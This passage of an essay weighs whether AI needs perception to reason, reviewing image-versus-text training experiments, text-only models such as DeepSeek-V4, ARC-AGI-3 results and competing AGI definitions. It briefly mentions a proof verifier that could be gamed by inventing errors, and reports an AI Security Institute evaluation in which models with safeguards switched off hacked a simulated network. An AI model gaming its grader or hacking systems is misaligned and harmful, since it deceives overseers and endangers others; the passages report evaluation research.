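$$L = E + \left(\frac{C_r}{C}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on ordinary text, and $r$ is the ratio of image data to text. $E$ and $\beta$ are the same for every mixture, but $C_r$ varies. To match a text-only model, a model with mixture $r$ needs $C_r/C_0$ times as much computation on text. Processing the image data as well brings its total computation to $1 + r$ times that amount. For the mixture with the most image data, $r = 0.3$ and $C_r/C_0$ is 0.899, so the total is $1.3 \times 0.899 \approx 1.169$ times that of the text-only model.

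| Image data relative to text | Computation on text | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 104.7% |
| 20% | 91.5% | 109.8% |
| 30% | 89.9% | 116.9% |

Adding images thus increased the total training needed to reach a given level of text prediction by about 5% to 17%. If the image data had taught the models nothing about ordinary text, the increases would have been 10%, 20% and 30%. The benefit probably came from the words accompanying the pictures rather than the pictures themselves, because blanking out the pictures in the October experiment left the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

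The July study also included two text-based spatial tests, one about mazes and one about maps. The largest model trained with the most images averaged 41.43% on them, compared with 35.95% for the text-only model. This comparison is shaky too, because the text-only model had scored 40.28% at the previous checkpoint. The models that received fewer images scored 39.28% (with 10%) and 38.04% (with 20%), so more images did not always mean a higher score.

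This also isn't independent confirmation of the October result, because the models trained with images seem to be the same in both studies. Their scores on the general language tests match almost to the last digit. Across the two studies, the largest models' averages on those 15 tests differ too little to mean much: 45.4% for the text-only model, 45.8% for the one with captions and padding, and 46.3% for the one with captions and pictures.

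### Training models to predict pictures

The models in both of these studies learned to predict words but not pictures, so their training may have done little to teach them what pictures contain. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate images and predict the next frame of a video, as well as to predict words. LeCun is a co-author, and the paper's introduction calls text a "lossy compression of reality".

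Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus about as many visual tokens. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on new web text. The model trained on text and video without captions did slightly better than the text-only model, and the one trained on text and captioned images did worst.

They attribute this to the captions, which are written differently from ordinary prose. Computer-written captions, which were the least like the web text, raised perplexity more than captions from the web. This seems to conflict with the July study, in which the text accompanying images helped somewhat. The difference may be because Wu and colleagues' data included whole illustrated documents, which read more like ordinary prose than captions do.

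Tong and colleagues found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data helped a model generate better images, but adding visual data to text hardly changed how well it predicted text. The comparison somewhat favours text, because one test of image quality measured how well the images matched a written request. Even so, training on video did little to improve the models' text prediction, although they had to predict the images themselves. Tong and colleagues did not test whether video improved reasoning in text.

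Their scaling laws suggest that anyone who repeated the padding experiment at a much larger size with the same data mixture might underestimate what pictures can contribute. They estimated that, as the computation $C$ grows, the best number of training tokens grows as $C^{0.53}$ for language and $C^{0.63}$ for vision. So when a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the amount of visual data it needs relative to text grows about 14-fold. The same calculation gives roughly a fivefold increase for models that, like Wu and colleagues', use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

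### Pages as pictures

Scientific papers contain figures, tables and equations that software often loses or garbles when it extracts the text. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this loss matters. They trained two versions of each of four existing models on the same scientific documents. One version learned to predict the extracted text. The other received images of the pages and learned to predict a vector for each successive patch. They then trained both versions identically to answer questions.

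The researchers gave them four tests in text only. The version trained on page images scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points. The gains were most consistent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions:

| Model | Before this training | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1% | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5% | 30.2% | 33.1% |
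| Llama 3.1 | 39.7% | 43.9% | 47.1% |

Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 benefited even though they were text-only models before this training. The page images also took up only about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the extracted text.

This does not necessarily contradict Chalmers. Both versions learned from the same documents, but the one trained on text got less information, because extracting the text discards figures and damages tables. Zhang and colleagues also sorted test problems by how much visual structure they contained. The two versions did about equally well on problems that were mostly text, and the version trained on page images had its largest advantage on problems full of figures, equations and tables. That is roughly what Chalmers would expect, although a model trained on page images may also be better at reading any figures in the test itself.

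The extracted text may also have been poor training material. In five of the 16 comparisons, training on it left the model slightly worse than before, so it was a weak baseline for the page images. The two versions also learned to predict different things, one words and the other vectors, which could account for part of the gain.

Scientific pages are mostly writing, and their diagrams are symbols drawn to explain something, so a model could learn a lot from them without learning what a cup looks like or how water pours. The experiment is a good reason to keep the figures when training a model on scientific papers, but it is only weak support for the view that intelligence has to begin with seeing the physical world.

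### Questions about sights, sounds and smells

If images teach a model anything that text leaves out, training on them should improve its answers to questions about how things look. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sensation. Most are about sight, including how a shape looks after someone folds or turns it. Others are about sound, touch, taste or smell, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it.

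Yang and colleagues compared four language models with versions to which developers had added vision. All four versions with vision scored higher, by 1.6 to 3.4 points and by 2.3 on average, though the researchers see no clear advantage in this. Model size made a larger difference, as it did in the padding experiment. Among text-only models, Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters scored 13 points higher than Qwen2 with 7 billion.

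Of the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, at 69%, compared with 86% for a group of graduate students. It scored lower than the students on questions about sight, 60% to 85%, but higher on questions about the other senses, 92% to 88%, although it could not hear, touch, taste or smell. Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the highest score on the visual questions, at 61%.

The likely reason is that the visual questions required a different kind of thinking. People often write about which foods are bitter and which fruits have rough skin, but hardly anyone writes down which way the lower half of a 3 opens when the numeral is cut in half horizontally. It opens to the left, and Claude chose up. The models did much worse on questions about turning and folding shapes than on questions about colour, so their weakness was more in spatial reasoning than in knowledge of appearances.

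Yang and colleagues also measured whether a model's vector for a sensory word, such as "small", was closer to the vector for a synonym ("little") than to the vector for an opposite ("big"). Text-only BERT was right 72% of the time, and VisualBERT, a version trained with images, was right 64% of the time. CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions, did best on visual words. It was correct on 75% of them but on only 65% of words for other senses. So learning from images can improve how a model represents visual words, but adding images to a language model does not guarantee an improvement.

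These models are well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Comparing the paired models is more useful, but it is a weaker test than the padding experiment, because developers added vision to language models that were already trained, and the extra training introduced differences other than exposure to images.

### How the results fit together

Wu and colleagues concluded that training on images helps with some reasoning in text, while Yang and colleagues concluded that it gives no clear advantage. Their results differ less than their conclusions. In the padding experiment, the largest model with images led by 1.9 points on average during training and by 4.4 at the end. In Yang and colleagues' four pairs, vision added 2.3 points. Both gains are small, and the questions are largely about space.

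Training on images could also make a model much better at spatial problems without noticeably changing its average loss on ordinary text, because very little of what people write depends on keeping track of a maze or a stack of blocks. Improvements in other uncommon kinds of reasoning could go unnoticed for the same reason if nobody thought to test for them.

So far, the evidence fits Chalmers's suggestion that images help when they supply information that the text lacks. Photographs add little to web text for most purposes, because people have written a lot about what they show. Photographs may add more about spatial arrangements, which are tedious to describe, and page images add the figures that text extraction loses. None of these experiments tests his prediction directly, because the images in each one contained information that the text-only model did not get.

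It is uncertain whether a much larger model would still show the spatial gain. The padding experiment used about 1% as many tokens as the 30 trillion that LeCun assumes for a large language model. A hundred times as much text might contain enough descriptions of mazes, maps and stacked boxes to make up for the missing pictures. But a larger model might also learn more from each picture, as larger models did when predicting captions from pictures.

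The models given padding instead of pictures still read text written mostly by people who could see, including captions for the missing pictures. The experiment therefore measures what pictures add to a large body of human writing. Pictures might have added far more if the writers had been blind.

None of these models learned by acting. Most received still images, and Tong and colleagues' video ran at one frame per second and showed events the model could not influence. Held and Hein's experiment with two kittens suggests a way to test whether this matters. One model would choose its own movements through a simulated house, while a second would receive the same images and text but have no control over where it went. If the first then did better on written problems about routes, objects and causes, the advantage would have to come from acting.

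## What AI systems have achieved with little or no perception

The matched experiments compared small models to show how much images add. Large models are better evidence of how far a system can get without images, but this evidence is less controlled because nobody has published a second copy of a large model trained on the same text with images added. The clearest cases are models that take in only text.

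### Olympiad proofs from text

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published several such models. Its main series reads and writes only text, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes support for other kinds of input as work in progress.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier model in this series to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Lean cannot check such proofs, so the researchers first needed another way to grade them. Mathematicians graded sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had fatal errors. The researchers then trained a verifier model to predict these grades and list the errors. They also trained a second model to check that the listed errors were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn full marks on a flawed proof by predicting its low grade correctly but inventing the errors.

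The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work. Leaving out a check on formatting, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade the model gave itself, and $m$ measures how well it justified that grade. If $m = 1$, a wrong proof that the model marks as perfect earns nothing, while a wrong proof that it marks as wrong earns 0.24. The model therefore learned to find its own mistakes, and all the feedback it learned from was text or numbers.

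For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the results and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

A lack of sight should hurt a model most in geometry. Shao and colleagues report that their model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both accept images, on 24 geometry problems of Chinese high-school competition level. But the proofs were graded by their own verifier, which they had also used to train the model. The olympiad result is more trustworthy because people graded it, and one of the five problems the model solved there was a geometry problem about two intersecting circles.

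The problem it missed was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. Most people would begin by drawing small grids, so sight might have helped. But it was also the hardest of the six problems, and very few human contestants solved it.

### One text-only model, many subjects

A system that only proves theorems is not generally intelligent, so DeepSeek-V4 is a more relevant case. Its larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, slightly more than LeCun assumes in his comparison with a four-year-old. The table shows DeepSeek-AI's comparison of this version with three leading models of early 2026, all of which accept images.

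| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 87.5% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37.7% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 57.9% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 75.6% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics contest) | 95.2% | 96.2% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
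| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks by typed command) | 67.9% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 3,206 | not tested | 3,168 | 3,052 |

The text-only model is slightly behind on most of these tests and ahead on programming contests, where its rating would place it 23rd among human competitors. DeepSeek-AI estimates that it trails the best models by three to six months. If a model needed images to reason at this level, the gap should be far larger. The lack of images might explain some of the gap, but so might differences in computation or in the quality of the training text. In the matched experiments, images made almost no difference to scores on general text tests.

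DeepSeek-V4 also writes formal proofs, and it scored all 120 points on the 2025 Putnam competition. It first wrote solutions in ordinary language, discarded the ones that failed its own checks, and used the rest to guide its proofs in Lean. NanoProof, whose training data is public, is still the purer example of achievement without perception, but its results are far more modest.

DeepSeek-AI also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30 office tasks in Chinese from 13 industries, including finance, education and law. Graders who did not know which model had produced each document judged its work at least as good as Claude Opus 4.6's in 63% of comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's presentation slides still needed a lot of visual improvement, as one would expect from a system that can write the instructions for a slide but cannot see the result.

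These comparisons come from the model's developer, and all the questions are in text, which favours a system that reads. They show that a single text-only model can perform about as well as its multimodal rivals in many subjects, but not that its training was free of perception. Sighted people wrote most of the text it learned from, and web text now also includes a good deal written by multimodal models.

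### The largest results of late 2026

The most impressive reasoning now comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their leading models on images as well as text. These models' achievements therefore show what a system can do by working with symbols, but not that the models could have done the same without training on images.

Two of the results are proofs in theoretical computer science. In a November 2026 post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes AI proofs, released by Anthropic and then by OpenAI, that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are

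$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc.$$

For larger tables, the two formulas still differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the AI systems proved that there is no comparably fast way to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

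Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse* discusses a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's AI. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, even slightly improving on the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the system only repeats what people have written.

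Software is the other field where long chains of reasoning succeed. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The usual method assumes that the chance of success falls with the task's length $t$ according to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply it falls and $h$ is the horizon. At $t = h$, the chance is one half. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three working days.

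The exact number is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that an error as large as the usual difference between two skilled people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

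*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger increase in difficulty than going from 3 minutes to 30. All the growth in AI time horizons since March 2025 has been in the range above 30 minutes.

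*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports a similar jump in hacking ability. Two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

These models still have limits in text. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included two of the strongest models in the world, both of which accept images, so a lack of visual input is not an obvious explanation.

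### Games made of numbers

ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a test of perception. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Players have to experiment to find out what each control does and what the goal is. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

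People see the games as coloured squares on a screen, but the programming interface supplies each frame as a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, with a number from 0 to 15 for each cell's colour. A model can therefore read a scene as at most 4,096 numbers, without recognising anything in a photograph. It still has to work out which cells belong to one object and notice when that object has moved, which is part of seeing.

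Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The standard setup supplies all the information needed to solve each game, so the points the model lost there had more to do with memory than with perception.

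GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. In the second setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded each scene in its own shorthand. For example, it once noted that it was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs to handle guards and moving patrols.

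By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on the standard setup are lower. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

These results support Ma and Narayanan's view that a digital environment can supply the interaction that intelligence needs. The models discovered rules by acting and observing what changed, without a camera or body. But every model that ARC Prize lists above 90% comes from a company that trains its models on images. The best DeepSeek score is 5.81%, for a small model from October. This does not show that images made the difference, because GPT-5.6, which accepts images, had scored only 7.78% in July. Nobody knows yet how a large text-only model of the newest generation would perform.

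ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent. The games have fixed rules, clear goals and no chance events, so they are far simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen.

### Pictures, cars and housework

Real pictures have been harder for AI than grids of numbers. *BabyVision* (2026) introduces 388 questions of the kinds that children aged 3 to 12 can answer with little or no help from language. They involve tasks such as telling similar shapes apart or following a line by eye. The multimodal models tested were consistently weak at them. This may be partly because the models had to answer in words. People would rather draw a path through a tangle of lines than describe it, so *BabyVision* also includes a version in which models answer by producing an image.

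*KidVis* (2026) compares 20 multimodal models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of visual task. The models often reported details that were biologically correct but not in the picture. This would happen if knowledge from text overrode the image, as when a model says that a dog drawn with five legs has four. The researchers liken the findings to Moravec's paradox.

Both tests date from January 2026, and models have improved so much since then that the results may be out of date. But Gemini 4 Argon did much worse than people on Villar-Corrales and colleagues' more recent test of matching sights with sounds, which suggests that the weakness persists.

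AI's progress in the physical world has been uneven. Waymo has carried passengers in driverless cars since 2020, but only in selected areas of certain cities. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though the robots still made mistakes. These are advances, but neither is close to a machine that can learn to drive in 20 hours or clear any dinner table.

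LeCun cites the limits of self-driving cars and household robots as evidence against language models, but a lack of perception cannot be what holds these machines back. Both have cameras, and many of the cars also have radar and laser scanners. Their record shows that acting in the physical world is hard to learn, even for systems that sense it, but it is little evidence of whether a system that never senses the world can reason. LeCun would answer that these machines learn from their cameras in the wrong way. He may be right, but that is an objection to how they learn rather than to a lack of sight.

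### Strong reasoning beside weak perception

Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability survives without another. This suggests that the surviving ability does not depend on the lost one. The stroke patients S.A. and P.R., for example, could still judge pictured events after losing much of their language. Similarly, a machine that reasoned well but perceived poorly would show that a system need not perceive well before it can reason well.

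Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a scene can be a grid of numbers, but it did far worse than people at matching sights with sounds. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in more than their inputs. Giving the model the same games twice, once as numbers and once as photographs of a screen, would improve it.

Even a perfect result of this kind would leave open whether *some* perception is necessary. Gemini 4 Argon has learned from a great many images, and poor perception might be enough for learning to reason, as it is for a child with bad eyesight. DeepSeek-V4 is a better example because it has never received an image, yet it reasons about science, mathematics and software almost as well as models that have.

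A driverless car, by contrast, can track dozens of pedestrians and cyclists at once but cannot reason about law or chemistry. Perceiving well is evidently not enough to produce general reasoning, which counts against Brooks's view that reasoning is the easy part.

The dissociation is less clear-cut if DeepSeek-V4's reasoning depends on what human writers perceived, as Harnad's account of meaning implies. A person who recovers from a stroke with her reasoning intact has done her own seeing and reasoning, whereas a text-only model starts with what billions of people have seen and measured, already sorted into concepts.

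How much an AI system's results rely on human perception depends on the subject. The steps of a Lean proof follow from axioms and rules that contain no facts about how anything looks. But people chose which definitions to study, and ideas such as distance and shape probably came partly from what they saw and touched. Advice on loading a dishwasher relies far more on human perception, since nearly all of it comes from people who have handled plates.

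One way to test how much AI systems depend on observations people have recorded is to train one without human text. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. It had no senses and no human observations to learn from, so strong reasoning in a narrow field requires neither. Nobody has done the same across a wide range of subjects, and it may be impossible, because history, law and medicine consist largely of facts about the world that somebody had to observe.

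The objection also changes the perception-first claim from "a system must perceive to become generally intelligent" to "someone must have perceived". The second claim may well be true of any system that knows history or medicine, but it gives a developer no reason to add a camera, because the observations are already in the text. The system would need a camera only to learn things that nobody has written down.

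### How the predictions have fared

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic had already failed by 2022. Others have done better, though few of them have had a fair test.

LeCun expected language models to do well at mathematics and programming and badly in the physical world. That is roughly what has happened, but the evidence supports his explanation less well than his prediction. The theorem provers and DeepSeek-V4 show that text is enough for a great deal of reasoning, while the cars and robots show that physical skill requires more than cameras. LeCun takes intelligence to be the ability to learn new tasks quickly, and ARC-AGI-3 tests much of that ability. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people to learn games it had never seen, although it had already learned from an enormous amount of other data.

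Brooks's view implies that reasoning without a base in sensing will break down outside tidy, narrow problems. DeepSeek-V4's results in law, education and finance count against that. All six models failed at Epoch AI's ordinary work, which gives his view some support, but only if messy work exposes a lack of sensing. Hong's result cannot show that it does, because the leading models had learned from images.

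Paolo and colleagues criticise language models for learning correlations instead of causes. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to discover causes by intervening, and the best models now do so with fewer interventions than people. But these causes operate in small artificial worlds, and the models had learned from images. None of these tests shows whether a text-only model would overlook uses for an unfamiliar physical object.

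Tan and Jaiswal forecast that a system confined to language will not cope with everyday tasks in uncontrolled surroundings. This has held up so far, but it was almost certain to, since such a system cannot move anything. In a fairer test, the system would direct a person around an unfamiliar kitchen. The task might still go wrong because the person did not think to mention something that anyone in the room could see, which would be a failure of perception in Tan and Jaiswal's sense.

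Zahavy's claim about new physical principles is still open. The Unique Games proof required a new construction, so AI can evidently invent as well as derive, but that proof is in mathematics, and Zahavy limits his claim to the physical sciences.

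## What AI research should include

DeepSeek-V4 reasons about law, science and software without ever having received an image. Whether that brings it close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on what "general" means. Published definitions differ on whether a generally intelligent system must see, hear or handle things, so people who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

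### Eighty points out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a score based on a theory of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of mental test results. The score has ten components worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

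A system that was perfect at everything except sight and hearing would score at most 72 out of 100. It would lose 20 points for sight and hearing themselves, and another 8 of the 10 points for working memory, because those are for remembering sounds and images or matching one with the other. A strict grader would take off a few more, since some tests of long-term memory and speed also involve films, pictures or voices.

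Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to test the mind rather than the limbs and sense organs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that they dropped from an earlier list of human abilities, which included smell, touch and the sense of movement. It is hard to see why touch should be treated differently from sight, since someone who recognises a key by feeling it in her pocket is interpreting sensory information, just as she is when she sees it on a table.

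People born blind could not score 100 either. The blind research engineer who wrote a doctoral thesis on the lambda calculus would score zero for interpreting pictures, yet nobody would doubt that he is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are measuring whether an AI system has the whole range of abilities of a typical educated adult, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But a system can reason about every subject as well as people do and still fall well short of AGI by their definition.

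### Averages and weakest links

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one component make up for failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages. If $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are the component scores, written as fractions of 1, then

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down further, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. For a system with eight perfect components and zero for sight and hearing, the two results are

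$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{10} = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(1^8 \times 0^2\right)^{1/10} = 0.$$

The same system therefore scores either 80% or 0% on progress toward AGI. To keep a single zero from making the whole score zero, Fourati replaces it with one millionth, which gives this system 6%. One thousandth would have given it 25%, so the result reflects the choice of substitute more than it reflects the system.

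Fourati prefers to average $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. The blind and deaf system with eight perfect components then scores about 28%, barely ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 24%. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories and less than half marks for retrieving them. This average is therefore a poor guide to how well either system could solve problems.

He penalizes imbalance because, he argues, human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. This is convincing for memory, since a system that forgets everything overnight will struggle with any long project. It is much less convincing for sight. People born blind reason about the same subjects as everyone else, and in the matched experiments, removing images made little difference to most reasoning in text. Multiplying the scores assumes that perception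 is a bottleneck, which is the point in dispute.

### Definitions that leave out the body

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rank systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In their view, being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a requirement.

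They add that a system might still need a body to acquire the knowledge that some non-physical tasks demand. The definition claim is therefore separate from the learning claim, since a system might have to make coffee, or do something like it, to become generally intelligent even if general intelligence does not include making coffee. Non-physical tasks can also require perception, as recognising a face in a photograph does. A text-only system could reach the "Competent" level only because the definition says *most* tasks, and whether it did would depend on how many of the chosen tasks involved pictures or sound. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for treating systems as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality instead. On such a scale, a lack of sight could count against a text-only system without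 disqualifying it.

DeepMind's more recent framework gives perception a larger role. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, and propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on each. They write that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But they count reading text directly as a form of perception, alongside sight and hearing, and add in a footnote that a system may not need every form of input to behave intelligently, although each will probably help.

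A text-only model could therefore pass or fail on perception depending on how an evaluator combines its excellent score for text with its zeros for pictures and sound. Burnell and colleagues leave that choice open, but they suggest that an AGI should understand a written passage at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

### Work, coffee and paper

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Building, farming, nursing and cleaning are economically valuable, so the definition seems to require a body, or at least control of robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. How much physical work the definition covers depends largely on whether "most" refers to tasks, hours worked or wages, since the share of physical work may be different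 for each.

Profit alone is an even looser test. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A text-only product could pass the profit test.

At the other extreme, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test in 2010, in which a machine has to enter an average American home, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes the test in a collection of rival definitions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has proposed five tasks, three of which a text-only system could attempt: understanding a novel, writing a long program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. The other two are understanding a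 film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

*Physical AI* (2026) calls the second kind of ability "physical AGI." A system with this ability would act effectively across many tasks, surroundings and bodies, and would learn what it did not know without anyone redesigning it for each task.

| Definition or test | Sight and hearing | Physical action |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 20 points of 100, plus 8 within working memory | Left out |
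| Morris and colleagues | Needed only if most of the chosen tasks use them | Not required, but adds generality |
| Burnell and colleagues | Part of one faculty in ten, which also includes text | One of several kinds of output |
| OpenAI's charter | Needed for some paid work | Unclear |
| Coffee test | Some way of sensing the kitchen is essential | Essential |
| Physical AGI | Sensing the surroundings is essential | Essential |

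In a July 2026 exchange with LeCun, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson used the phrase "problems that can be solved on paper", which covers proofs, contracts, programs and most exam questions. Dina reports that in Paris the same month, LeCun granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but said that they would not lead to real intelligence. Someone who calls a system generally intelligent because it can solve any problem on paper can still agree with LeCun about everything the system can and cannot do.

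Changing the definition of AGI will not settle the disagreement about what a system that has learned only from text can do. Designing a bridge, diagnosing an illness from a case history and proposing a new law of physics can all be done on paper, but LeCun and Zahavy would expect such a system to do some of these badly, because people who do them well draw on what they have seen and felt.

### What Turing recommended

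Alan Turing considered whether a thinking machine should have a body before AI was a field. In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he imagined replacing a man's parts one by one with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which he thought would endanger ordinary citizens. He believed this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical.

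In "Intelligent Machinery" (1948), Alan Turing proposed exploring what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. He listed chess and other games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable subjects for it to work on. He favored games and cryptography because they need little contact with the outside world, which is also true to a lesser extent of translation and mathematics. He considered language learning the most impressive option because it is the most human of these activities, but thought it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

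Turing's list of research subjects has aged well, except for his doubt that machines could learn language without sense organs and movement. Text-only models have done so, and machines learned most of the other subjects on the list through language. The models learned from an enormous quantity of writing by people who could sense and move, a source of experience that Turing did not consider.

By 1950 Turing was less sure that a learner needed eyes. He wrote that a machine taught like a child might have neither legs nor eyes, and that Helen Keller showed education was possible as long as teacher and pupil could communicate somehow. Keller did still have touch. He also guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions, and thought a billion binary digits would be enough for a machine to do well in his conversation test, at least against a blind opponent. This was optimistic,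 since even a small language model today, with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 times as much.

Turing suggested that researchers could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both.

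### Robots or softbots

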